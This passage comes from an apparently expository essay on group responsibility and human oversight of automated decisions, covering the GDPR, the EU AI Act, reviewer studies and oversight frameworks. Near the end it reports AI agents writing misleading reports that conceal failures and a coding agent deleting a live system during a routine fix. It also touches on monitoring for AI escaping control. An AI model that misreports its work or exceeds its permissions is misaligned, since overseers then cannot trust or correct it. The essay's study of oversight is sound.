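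### Four cases

The table applies the conditions to the two crews from earlier sections and to two invented organisations. One is a benefits agency whose program scores each claim for fraud risk and suspends payments when the score is above 80 out of 100. The other is an aircraft manufacturer that uses AI agents to buy parts and schedule inspections.

| Condition | Navigation team | Vincennes CIC | Benefits agency | Manufacturer |
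|---|---|---|---|---|
| Represents the world | Yes, in its log and chart | Yes, but inconsistently | Yes, in its files and scores | Yes, in its records and plans |
| Has goals of its own | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes, within the law | Yes |
| Acts on both | Mostly by reporting positions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Faces morally significant choices | Rarely as a team | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can judge those choices | Only through individual members | Mainly through the captain | Yes for the policy, less clearly for each claim | Depends on where the people are |
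| Has control over them | Little | Yes, mainly through the captain | Yes | Yes, if people can stop the AI agents |
| Role of the machine | Instrument | Instrument and part of the procedure | Part of the procedure | Possibly a member |

The sailors' own goals seem to explain what the navigation team did, both in the ordinary fix cycle and when the gyrocompass failed. The best evidence that the team had a goal of its own is that it kept fixing the ship's position by a new method after the failure, since a system that reaches the same end by different means is behaving like an agent. But the team still looks more like people carrying furniture together than like a company. The captain also decided where the ship went, so the team had few morally significant choices of its own.

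The combat information center (CIC) of the Vincennes had much more power to act, but its representations conflicted. Its computers showed a climbing aircraft with a civil code, while several of its people believed a fighter was descending. A group agent can have false beliefs, as a person can, but it needs some way to notice and resolve contradictions among them. The CIC left the decision whether to fire to the captain, who had his superior's permission. Giving one member the final say always avoids the discursive dilemma, but it also means that the group has no view on whether to fire apart from that member's.

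Treating the CIC as a unit, however, weakens its excuse, which might be poor even if every crew member had a good one. Admiral Crowe excused the captain because the captain had relied on his team, but the team as a whole had the correct altitude in its computers. List requires only that an agent have reasonable access to the information it needs, and the unit arguably had that, though no procedure ensured that the figure reached the captain.

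Philosophers call a shortfall of this kind a responsibility gap. List describes Pettit's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the operating company was extremely sloppy, but nobody was found legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List thinks that holding the company responsible could have closed the gap, but he warns that the gap alone doesn't prove that the company was responsible.

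The CIC may fail the conditions even if it acted intentionally as a group. *The collective fallacy* (2013) argues that a group of moral agents can act together intentionally without itself being a moral agent. The US Navy is a much stronger candidate. It keeps its aims as crews change, can respond to criticism, and writes rules for using force, which it revised after the attack on the USS Stark. If a group agent was to blame for the shootdown, it was more likely the Navy, or the United States, than the CIC's crew and computers.

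Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how group agents begin. Pettit thinks people become a group agent by starting to reason as a group, but it is hard to see how they could do that together unless they already were one. The puzzle is less serious for a watch team because the Navy created it and gave it its procedures, but that is also a reason to think the team's goals were the Navy's.

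The benefits agency was plausibly a group agent before it bought the program. It has a legal purpose, keeps records, makes decisions and answers complaints, so there is no need to suppose that the agency and the program have formed a new agent. The threshold of 80 is agency policy, and the agency can change it or switch the program off, so it meets the conditions for responsibility for that policy. Responsibility for a single suspension is harder to establish. If nobody at the agency can find out why a claim scored 85, the agency may be unable to judge whether suspending that claimant's income was right. This would be a weak excuse, because the agency chose a system whose scores it could not explain.

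The manufacturer also qualifies as a group agent, but its AI agents make it harder to say where its intentions come from. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) contrasts List's view with the view that a corporation's intentions always originate in its members. Suppose the AI purchasing agent switches to a cheaper bolt, and no person considered the change. Someone who thinks the intention must originate in a member has to either count the AI agent as a member with intentions or trace the change to the managers' general wish to cut costs. Tracing it to the managers looks reasonable for a bolt, but becomes less plausible if AI agents plan most of what the company does.

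### Who answers for a mixed group?

List suggests that a group agent is a kind of AI whose hardware is social instead of electronic, so corporate responsibility is already an example of AI responsibility. But he notes that people make up a company, whereas they only cause an AI system to exist, much as parents cause a child to exist without being answerable for everything the child does as an adult. An AI system could therefore, in principle, be responsible for its own actions, though he did not think any existing system met the conditions. In the meantime, he wants regulators to allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or their legal representatives, are fit to bear responsibility.

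In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that a robot's history would prevent it from being morally responsible, even if it had every ability a moral agent needs. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that a person's autonomy depends partly on how they acquired their values. Engineers build a robot to be as it is, so, they argue, it lacks the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires. They also argue that hybrids of people and machines cannot be morally responsible. Christian Neuhäuser had proposed that a robot could carry part of the responsibility for what such a hybrid does, but Hakli and Mäkelä reply that something that cannot be a moral agent cannot be partly responsible either.

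An obvious objection is that founders design companies too, so if having a designer rules out responsibility, companies may not be responsible for anything. Hakli and Mäkelä can accept this, because they also doubt that groups are morally responsible. In their earlier paper *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, they call it the standard view that collectives are not responsible moral agents, whereas List describes it as widely accepted that some corporations are. The argument about design is much less persuasive for someone who agrees with List. Even if a robot can't share the blame, the organisation it works in might still be responsible, just as a company can be to blame for a fire although its building cannot.

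David Storrs-Fox defends a middle position in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, published by Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. He argues that an agent is to blame only if it has some grasp of moral matters, which a dog lacks. A company made up of people can grasp moral matters through them, and it doesn't lose this ability when some of its staff are AI agents. But he adds that a group is to blame for a particular action only if it could apply this grasp to that action. A mixed group can do this only if people play an appropriate part in producing the action.

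Suppose the manufacturer's cheaper bolts fail and an aircraft crashes. If a safety engineer had reviewed the change and could have stopped it, the company could have applied its moral grasp to the decision and may be to blame. If one AI agent proposed the change, another approved it and no person could have intervened, Storrs-Fox's condition suggests the company is not to blame for the change. A company could then apparently avoid blame by removing people from dangerous decisions. The best reply is that the company would still be to blame for removing them, because its managers chose to do so and could have foreseen the danger.

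Storrs-Fox argues that we may not be able to blame the human staff as a group and leave the machines out, because the humans may not form a group agent on their own. The left-handed employees of a company, for example, have no goals or actions of their own as a group, and replacing all their right-handed colleagues with AI agents would not give them any. The mixed group may be the only group agent there is. He concludes that there will often be good reason to require AI agents to act only as members of mixed groups, so that there is someone to hold responsible for what they do.

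This rule would exclude a company with no people in it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that AI agents could form fully automated corporations, either by design or through markets for AI services, with beliefs and goals distinct from those of their members. Such a corporation could meet List's conditions for agency but may not meet the conditions for responsibility. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that groups of AI agents divide up work and follow routines as organisations do, but that their behaviour depends on things like protocols, memory and tools, not on human motivation, trust or moral agency. On Storrs-Fox's view, an automated corporation made up of such agents could do serious harm without being to blame for it.

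Storrs-Fox does not specify which roles people must fill for a mixed group to be responsible. A person whose name is on the approval form for a new bolt but who never sees the test results would hardly be applying the company's moral understanding to it. An engineer who set the testing rules a year earlier might be doing so without ever hearing about that bolt.

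## Human review as a step in the decision

Legislators have had to be more specific than Storrs-Fox about which people must take part in a decision, and when. In Europe they have mostly started with an individual, such as the loan officer who signs a refusal or the doctor who confirms what a program found on a scan. This is component-level oversight, which assigns oversight to a particular person at a set point in the decision process.

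### The word "solely"

The European data protection directive of 1995 gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affected them and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate, for example, their creditworthiness or performance at work. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, keeps the word "solely". AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the rule as a general ban with exceptions, such as when a contract requires the decision or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

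Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018 say that a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Without this requirement, a company could avoid the ban by paying someone to click "confirm". The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their involvement had been much more than symbolic.

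A harder problem arises when one company produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. When she asked about the score, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, the woman might have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing. The court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score before the rule applies.

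The European Commission has since proposed loosening Article 22 to make automated decisions easier. A draft compromise among the member states appears to have dropped that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

The United Kingdom rewrote its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone applying this test has to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. This makes it harder to pass off a token reviewer as a real one, and the clerk who clicks "confirm" would probably not count as meaningful involvement. But the Act also relaxes the rule by allowing most solely automated decisions, as long as people can find out about them, object, contest the result and get a human to intervene. It keeps tighter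 limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

Article 22 contains little about what a reviewer should be able to do. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is much more detailed, at least for the systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission, these include programs that score exams, sort job applications or produce credit scores that can cost someone a loan. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, which requires companies to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the overseer to:

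- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or bring the system to a safe stop

Whoever uses the system must then choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Requiring authority partly addresses Woods's 1985 worry about users who were responsible for a machine's answers but had no real power over them.

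The requirement about automation bias looks the weakest. The participants in the nursing experiment would not have known from a general warning which predictions to distrust.

Article 14 requires a second person only when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may then act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Whether the checks are separate greatly affects how many errors get through. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts one false match in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one in 25. If the second reviewer goes along with the first one's approval, the pair will still accept one in five. Even two people who never speak may make the same mistake, because a face recognition program's false matches tend to look like the person it was searching for.

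EU or national law can waive the second check for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where legislators consider it disproportionate, even though a false match in these settings can lead to someone being detained.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank that starts using a credit-scoring program in early 2027 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never have to meet Article 14.

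Companies also have little official guidance on what effective oversight involves. Standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards, and by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated briefing *AI Act* (2025). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, are not binding and mainly concern which systems the rules cover. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that under the draft, adding a human reviewer does not stop a system from being high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for. This removes an incentive that Article 22 creates by letting companies escape the GDPR's ban if they involve a person.

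### Necessary or able to correct

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that Articles 22 and 14 require different kinds of human involvement in a decision. Their test is what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision is made, the person's contribution is necessary, and they compare that person to a gate. If the decision goes ahead anyway, the person can only correct it, like someone standing by a switch. Engineers often call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop".

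A well-known scale of automation places two forms of human review on adjacent levels. At the lower level, the computer acts only if a human approves, and at the next, it acts unless a human vetoes the action within a limited time. Although the second arrangement is only one level higher, it changes what happens when the reviewer does not respond. If a loan officer never responded, none of the computer's decisions would take effect under the first arrangement, but all of them would under the second.

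A reviewer's role can differ from one decision to another. If a bank's program can approve loans by itself but needs an officer's signature to refuse one, the officer is necessary for refusals but can only correct approvals. A reviewer who can stop a decision before it takes effect may help the current applicant, while one who audits last month's decisions or sets limits in advance can only help later applicants. Baum and Laux suggest that limits set in advance may still work for AI agents that act too quickly for anyone to review each step.

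Baum and Laux ask separately whether the person could have reached the same judgment without the machine. A surgeon who sees the edges of a tumour through a computer-generated overlay could not have done so. They call this "hybrid intelligence" and describe the surgeon and the machine as an integrated cognitive system. They borrow the idea from work on the extended mind, but say explicitly that it does not commit them to joint agency.

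An invented loan application shows how the two distinctions combine. A freelance translator earns a good living from three large payments a year. The bank's program treats the months without income as a sign of unemployment and scores the application as a refusal. The officer who might catch this could be working in any of four ways:

| | Judges independently | Judges through the program |
|---|---|---|
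| **Necessary for a refusal** | Reads the bank statements and contracts, forms a view, compares it with the score, and signs or declines to sign | Has to sign, but sees only the program's summary, "irregular income, high risk" |
| **Can correct a refusal** | Can stop any refusal before it goes out at five o'clock, and reads the documents in some of the files | Can stop any refusal before five, but looks only at those the program marks as doubtful, and has learned from years of scores what a risky applicant looks like |

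An officer who has to sign the decision will probably notice the mistake if they read the contracts. If they see only the summary, they probably won't, because the translator's income really is irregular and nothing on the screen suggests that this is normal for the job. An officer with a veto and access to the documents can catch the mistake only by opening the right file, and one who reads 20 of the day's 200 refusals at random has a one in ten chance of doing so. An officer who relies on the program's list of uncertain cases may never see the file, because the program rated this refusal as high-confidence.

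A reviewer who must sign a decision is therefore not necessarily a better check than one who can veto it. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared person with a veto, as Article 14 seems to require, may protect people better than one who takes part in the decision, as Article 22 seems to require. Judging a case through the program can still be useful. A credit score may reflect patterns in millions of accounts that no officer could find by reading one file, just as the surgeon's overlay shows what the eye cannot see. Relying on the score makes the officer better informed but less able to check the program.

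Baum and Laux go further and define oversight as a corrective role. A person who must approve every decision is part of the process, and can oversee it only by also taking on a second role. One part of Article 14 fits this definition poorly. Two people must confirm a face match before anyone acts on it, and the Act lists their confirmation under human oversight. This does not contradict Baum and Laux, who say that they are not trying to interpret the Act's own terms. But it does suggest that a compulsory signature can be a reasonable form of oversight when the signers are independent and the decisions are few.

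### What reviewers have done in practice

Counting how often reviewers overrule the machine is the simplest way to check whether they do their job, but the count alone is hard to interpret. If a program is wrong in 5% of cases, a perfect reviewer will overrule it 5% of the time. A reviewer who overrules 5% of cases at random will have the same rate but catch only about 5% of the errors. Telling the two apart requires a record of which outputs were wrong, which organisations rarely have.

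In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. Since 2016, a program has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and nobody noticed at the time. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the original ones in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

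The screeners had changed their decisions in response to the program, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's account, which was not part of the program's input, and they could look at the family's records themselves. In Baum and Laux's terms, they were necessary to the decision and still able to judge independently.

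This is unusually good evidence because the errors were real and the screeners did not know that anyone was testing them. It does not show that they were right about the children, because the "correct" score is only the one the program would have given without the fault, and that score could itself have been a poor guide to a child's safety. A later study of the same office, by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues in 2022, compared the screeners' decisions with those the program would have made alone. The program alone would have produced a gap of about 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and the screeners reduced it to about 9. The smaller gap shows that the staff affected the results, but it does not prove that their decisions were better.

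Elsewhere reviewers have had much less effect. In Poland, a program introduced in 2014 sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Job centre staff could change the group, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a civil liberties group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. In Spain, police use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. Eticas, which audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the program's rating about 95% of the time. Neither figure proves that the staff were careless, because neither study identified the program's mistakes. Still, fewer than one change in a hundred seems surprisingly low for a program that sorted people using a short questionnaire.

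The time a reviewer spends is sometimes better evidence of real review than the number of changes the reviewer makes. ProPublica reported in 2023 that, over two months, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims flagged by a program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of the process. If the figure is right, even competent doctors could not have read the patients' files.

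The organisation can also make it easier to agree than to disagree. The UK Home Office uses a program that recommends what to do in immigration cases. According to documents that Privacy International obtained and the Guardian reported on in 2024, officials who rejected a recommendation had to explain why in writing, while those who accepted it only had to click a button. The Allegheny screeners sometimes faced a similar obstacle and overruled the program anyway, but such obstacles make a low rate of disagreement harder to interpret as approval.

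### Someone to hear reasons

The best argument for a named reviewer is that applicants can reason with that person and hold them to account, even if the reviewer catches few errors. The translator could explain to a loan officer that three payments a year is normal in her line of work, and the officer could accept this reason and approve the loan. If the officer still refused, she could ask why, and the officer would have to defend the refusal or admit a mistake. A program that scores applications can do none of this, and even a chatbot that discussed the matter politely could not be held to account for the answer. Pettit requires that an organisation be able to respond to moral reasons, which is easier if it employs somebody whose job is to do so.

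This is mainly an argument for a reviewer whom people can reach after a decision, rather than one who signs every decision. An officer who has to sign 210 refusals in a seven-hour day has two minutes for each. If only ten applicants object, the officer can spend 42 minutes on each objection and will also have heard something that was not in the file. But many people with a good case will not object, because they don't know what went wrong or assume that nothing can be done. An organisation that relied only on complaints would leave their cases uncorrected.

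Critics reply that the reviewer often serves mainly to reassure the public. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to the claims companies make to look greener than they are. They point out that European law has rewarded companies for using it, since some of the GDPR's protections apply only to solely automated decisions. They also quote the legal scholar Ben Green, who wrote in 2022 that oversight policies rest on an unexamined assumption "that people are able to effectively oversee algorithmic decision-making". More seriously, Green argues that such policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid answering for the harm, because a human appears to be in charge.

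Wilson and colleagues also object to the word "loop". Engineers first used it for machines such as remotely operated robots, where the operator sends an instruction and sensors report what happened. Most decision systems provide no such feedback. A loan officer who refuses the translator never finds out whether she would have repaid, so gets no chance to learn which scores to distrust. This seriously weakens the hope that reviewers will improve with experience, since people in the experiments worked better with AI when they got feedback.

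The reviewer may also take the blame for a system that somebody else designed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If the translator's bank gives its officer two minutes and a one-line summary, the managers who set those conditions have more to answer for than the officer, who is responsible for little beyond signing.

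*Humanwashing* makes an argument about language and incentives and offers no new data on reviewers at work. The Allegheny study is a good reason not to assume that every reviewer is ineffective. Still, the critics establish that a reviewer's job title is no evidence that the review works, so regulators need a way to test it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether the oversight works. An inspector with a checklist could confirm that the loan officer has a training certificate and an override button. To find out whether the officer catches mistakes, the inspector could add applications with known errors to the day's pile and count how many the officer stops.

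## Oversight as a property of the whole organisation

Suppose the inspector adds 50 applications with known errors to the loan officer's pile, and the officer stops only ten. Other people decide how many files the officer gets each day, what the screen shows, and how the program treats an irregular income. They could probably do more about the missed errors than the officer could by being more careful. In system-level oversight, the check on the program is therefore the whole arrangement, including its design, staffing, monitoring and audit, and someone's power to withdraw the program.

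### Justifying a system before anyone uses it

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that most research gives little reason to expect people to do this reliably. This may be too pessimistic for some workplaces, since the Allegheny County screeners were less likely to follow scores that were faulty. Green also argues that, however good the reviewers are, an agency that would not trust an algorithm without people frequently correcting it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

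In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they chose to deploy such an unreliable tool.

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual circumstances and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A reliable algorithm could make routine decisions largely by itself, while people would make decisions that need a lot of discretion if the algorithm was unreliable. In intermediate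 cases, people would decide alone unless experiments showed that the algorithm improved their decisions. Green suggests running these experiments with members of the public first, and then with the staff who would use the algorithm.

The agency then has to publish its justification and get approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

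The public stage is the less certain part of the proposal. The agency writing the report presumably wants the algorithm, councillors may lack the expertise to challenge it, and a majority can approve something that harms a minority. Green calls public participation an open challenge. But the written justification would at least show who chose the system and what evidence they had.

### Regulating people and machines together

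*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) draws on cognitive systems engineering to criticise how legislators add people to automated decisions. It describes a "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", like those that followed Fitts's 1951 proposal. A legislator sees that algorithms are fast but inflexible, and adds a person to supply the flexibility. This may slow the process and still leave the person no time to think about each case.

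Their example of American opioid prescriptions shows why the person's formal authority may not help. Many states require doctors to consult an algorithm that scores a patient's risk. The company that makes it insists that the score should not replace the doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who overrules it risks prosecution for overprescribing, and better training would not remove that threat.

Crootof and colleagues therefore want legislators to regulate the whole human-machine system. Meg Leta Jones had likewise urged policymakers to follow systems engineers in recognising that people and machines depend on each other. American railway rules already do some of this. Companies that design equipment to stop trains automatically must ensure that it keeps the operator involved, gives enough warning before the operator has to act, and explains what it is doing. They must also record their assumptions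 about human performance so that someone can later compare them with experience. Under such a rule, a bank would have to record its assumption that an officer can check a refusal in two minutes, and then find out whether it was true.

Railway regulators have a clear aim, since they can count crashes and deaths. Crootof and colleagues doubt that anyone could measure as easily whether a person in the loop protects dignity or fairness.

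They also complained that under the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act, "nobody is really responsible for the human-machine system as a whole", because one company would build the system and another would use it according to the builder's instructions. The final Act addresses part of this complaint by requiring the company using the system to appoint competent overseers with authority, but it still divides the duties between the two companies.

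### Control without someone at the controls

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven explained in 2018 how people might control a machine that nobody is operating at the time. They were writing partly about autonomous weapons, and they set two conditions for "meaningful human control":

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts.
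- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and its likely effects, and understands that others may fairly hold them to account for those effects.

The translator's bank fails the tracking condition even if an officer signs every refusal. The bank has good reason to refuse people who cannot repay, but its program refuses her because her income arrives in three payments a year. A bank with no officer reviewing individual cases could meet both conditions if its program responded to people's ability to repay and a manager understood the program and was accountable for it. Captain Rogers turned the firing key himself, but the decision to fire did not track the fact that the aircraft was climbing.

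The tracking condition is hard to apply when people in an organisation want different things. A sales manager may want more loans and a risk manager fewer defaults, so someone still has to decide which reasons the program should follow.

### How much follows from treating people and machines as one system

The engineers showed that separate tests of people and machines don't predict how well they perform together. This is a good reason to test and design them together, but it doesn't settle who should oversee them. A navy could treat a watch team as a unit and still hold only the captain accountable for it. Green argues mainly from evidence that reviewers miss errors, and someone could accept that evidence while believing that all thinking happens inside individual heads.

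An analyst can explain a mistake by drawing the system's boundary around whatever helped to cause it, but to prevent the next one, the analyst must also include somebody with the power to change the cause. In the translator's case, that person may be a programmer at another company whom the loan officer has never met.

Overseeing a joint system does not require it to be an agent. A hospital can track its diagnostic program's mistakes and switch the program off whether or not the hospital and program together have beliefs or goals. People choose what to monitor and when to intervene, as they do when they inspect a bridge.

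### Layers of oversight in a hospital

Gaube and colleagues developed a framework that organisations can fill in for their own AI systems. Its "task layer" contains the people and equipment doing a job, and its "oversight layer" contains those that monitor the job and intervene. Each layer also includes the rules, staffing and time that affect the work.

In the radiology example, the task is to find bleeding on CT scans of the head. The task layer includes a program that highlights suspicious areas and gives the probability of a bleed, the radiologists who read the scans, and the hospital's protocols. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, a safety officer who watches for changes in the program's performance, the software that records diagnoses for them, and the time the hospital gives them for this work. A radiologist who notices a mistake and overrides the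 program has a role in both layers.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight further by what people monitor and what they can change:

| Kind of oversight | Who does it | What they monitor | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reading the scan | The program's output for one patient | Override it, get a second opinion or alert the stroke team |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers | Patterns across many patients, such as false alarms and overrides | Retrain the program, change procedures, or restrict or suspend its use |
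| Compliance | Compliance officers and regulators | Whether the hospital and supplier follow the law, their contracts and the program's approved use | Require corrections or withdraw approval |

Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and the program starts to miss small bleeds on the scanner's images. Two radiologists each correct a report on different days, which protects those two patients, but neither radiologist knows about the other's case. The safety officer sees both corrections in the records and notices that both sets of images came from the new scanner. To protect future patients, a committee then stops staff from using the program with that scanner until the supplier has fixed the problem.

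The hospital's needs also depend on which of the framework's three aims it has chosen. Handover, the least demanding, requires enough radiologists who can still read scans if images stop reaching the program's server. Error detection requires radiologists to notice when the program is running but giving wrong answers. Synergy, the most demanding, also requires them not to override its correct answers.

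The framework came out of a seminar in Germany in 2025. Filling it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and radiology revealed gaps. In the hiring case, there was a risk that neither of two officially appointed overseers would take responsibility. This is evidence that the framework helps people examine their plans. Showing that it prevents harm would require comparing organisations that use it with others that don't.

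### Where to remove the errors

A simple calculation shows why the choice between better review and a better program matters. Suppose a program makes 10,000 decisions and 500 of them are wrong. If reviewers never overturn a correct decision, then:

errors left = decisions × error rate × share of errors the reviewer misses

| Arrangement | Errors left |
|---|---|
| An independent reviewer who catches 80% | 100 |
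| A reviewer who sees only the program's summary and catches 20% | 400 |
| Two such reviewers who miss the same cases | 400 |
| Two such reviewers whose mistakes are independent | 320 |
| Half as many errors at the source, then one reviewer who catches 20% | 200 |

A second reviewer adds nothing if both reviewers rely on the same summary and miss the same cases. Even if their mistakes were fully independent, it would take eight of these weak reviewers to catch more errors than the one who catches 80%. Halving the errors at the source still helps if the reviewer then becomes careless, since at most 250 errors can get through. Halving the errors and using the stronger reviewer works best, with only 50 errors getting through.

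Someone has to be able to halve the errors. If half of the 500 come from the way the program treats irregular income, reviewers could correct those cases one by one, but they would see the same mistake again next month unless the people who set the program's rules changed the rule behind it.

The calculation is generous to the reviewers because it assumes that they never overturn a correct decision. The weak reviewer fixes only 100 wrong decisions, so wrongly overturning just over 1% of the 9,500 correct ones would cancel the benefit. The stronger reviewer, who fixes 400, could overturn about 4% before doing more harm than good. This is a realistic concern, since Green cites several studies in which people's overrides tended to make an algorithm's decisions worse.

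### When there is too much to review

Reviewers often start by checking everything. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. They often went through the answers one at a time, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline answers. They also wanted a clearer idea of what their job was.

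AI agents make the problem much worse. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one. Checking them all would take about 83 hours, which is more than ten people could do in an eight-hour day. A supervisor may also have to follow a long plan to see why one action is dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents can give misleading explanations of their behaviour and write reports that conceal failures. A supervisor who reads only the agent's report is therefore in the same position as the weak reviewer in the calculation.

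Checking a random 200 of the 10,000 actions would take under two hours and give a rough idea of how often the agents go wrong. But if only one action was disastrous, the check would have a 2% chance of finding it, and by then it would already have happened. An organisation can instead limit what agents can do. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in December 2025, Amazon's cloud business gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix. The agent deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. An agent fixing a routine bug doesn't normally need permission to delete a live system, and withholding that permission would have prevented the deletion however fast the agent was.

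Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many agents, and that these systems might need limits set before deployment. Mitchell and colleagues argue, in effect, that such limits are not enough, because nobody can test every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. People therefore still need to supervise agents as they work. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to make agents pause at important points and to help supervisors regain their understanding of the situation. They also want employers to rotate supervisors, train them to recognise fatigue and keep their professional skills in use.

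The two approaches can be combined. A company could let its agents read files and run tests freely, but require approval before they delete data or spend money. If this left 20 approvals a day, a supervisor could spend ten minutes on each and finish in under three and a half hours. Most of the protection would come from whoever wrote the list of actions that need approval, since the supervisor could not make up for a dangerous action missing from it.

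The organisation also has to monitor its supervisors. Bollinger and colleagues found that as agents prove useful, people check their work less critically and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. They recommend studying how people respond to agents as well as what the agents do. A company could, for instance, record how long each approval takes and investigate if the average drops to two seconds. Mitchell and colleagues warn that careless approvals may also end up in the data that developers use to train later models.

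Bollinger and colleagues also call for monitors who are independent of AI companies and use public evidence, such as conversations that users have shared. They drew these proposals from existing research and 14 expert interviews, and had not tested them on a confirmed case of an AI system escaping human control. They acknowledge that public evidence alone cannot reveal such a case in real time.

### Harm that monitoring finds too late

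Monitoring thousands of decisions can reveal a pattern that no single reviewer would see, but only after the program has made the same mistake several times. A monthly safety report would come too late to help a patient with bleeding in the brain.

Averages can also hide serious harm to a small group. In Gaube and colleagues' hiring example, an AI system scores recorded interviews, and its transcripts are less accurate when the sound is poor and English is not the applicant's first language. Suppose these applicants make up 5% of the total, and the system misjudges 20% of them and 2% of everyone else. The overall error rate is 2.9%, so an alarm set at 5% would not go off. Reporting this group's error rate separately would reveal the problem, if someone had thought to do it.

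Both difficulties are reasons to combine system-level oversight with individual review. How much review an organisation needs depends partly on how quickly a mistake becomes permanent. A radiologist should look at an urgent scan straight away, whereas a bank can often reverse a refusal a week later. Faster monitoring would help, but it cannot protect the first person harmed by an unexpected fault.

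The layers can also fail together. A hospital may use radiologists' overrides as a sign that its program is making mistakes. If the radiologists stop checking carefully, they will override the program less often, and it will seem to have improved. The safety officer therefore needs evidence that does not depend on those radiologists' judgement, such as the results of later scans.

### Duties that nobody performs

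When several people share oversight, each may assume that another will act. On the USS Gettysburg, people with enough information to see the captain's mistake did not intervene firmly enough to stop it. An organisation can reduce this risk by giving each duty to a named person and making clear who can suspend the system without asking permission.

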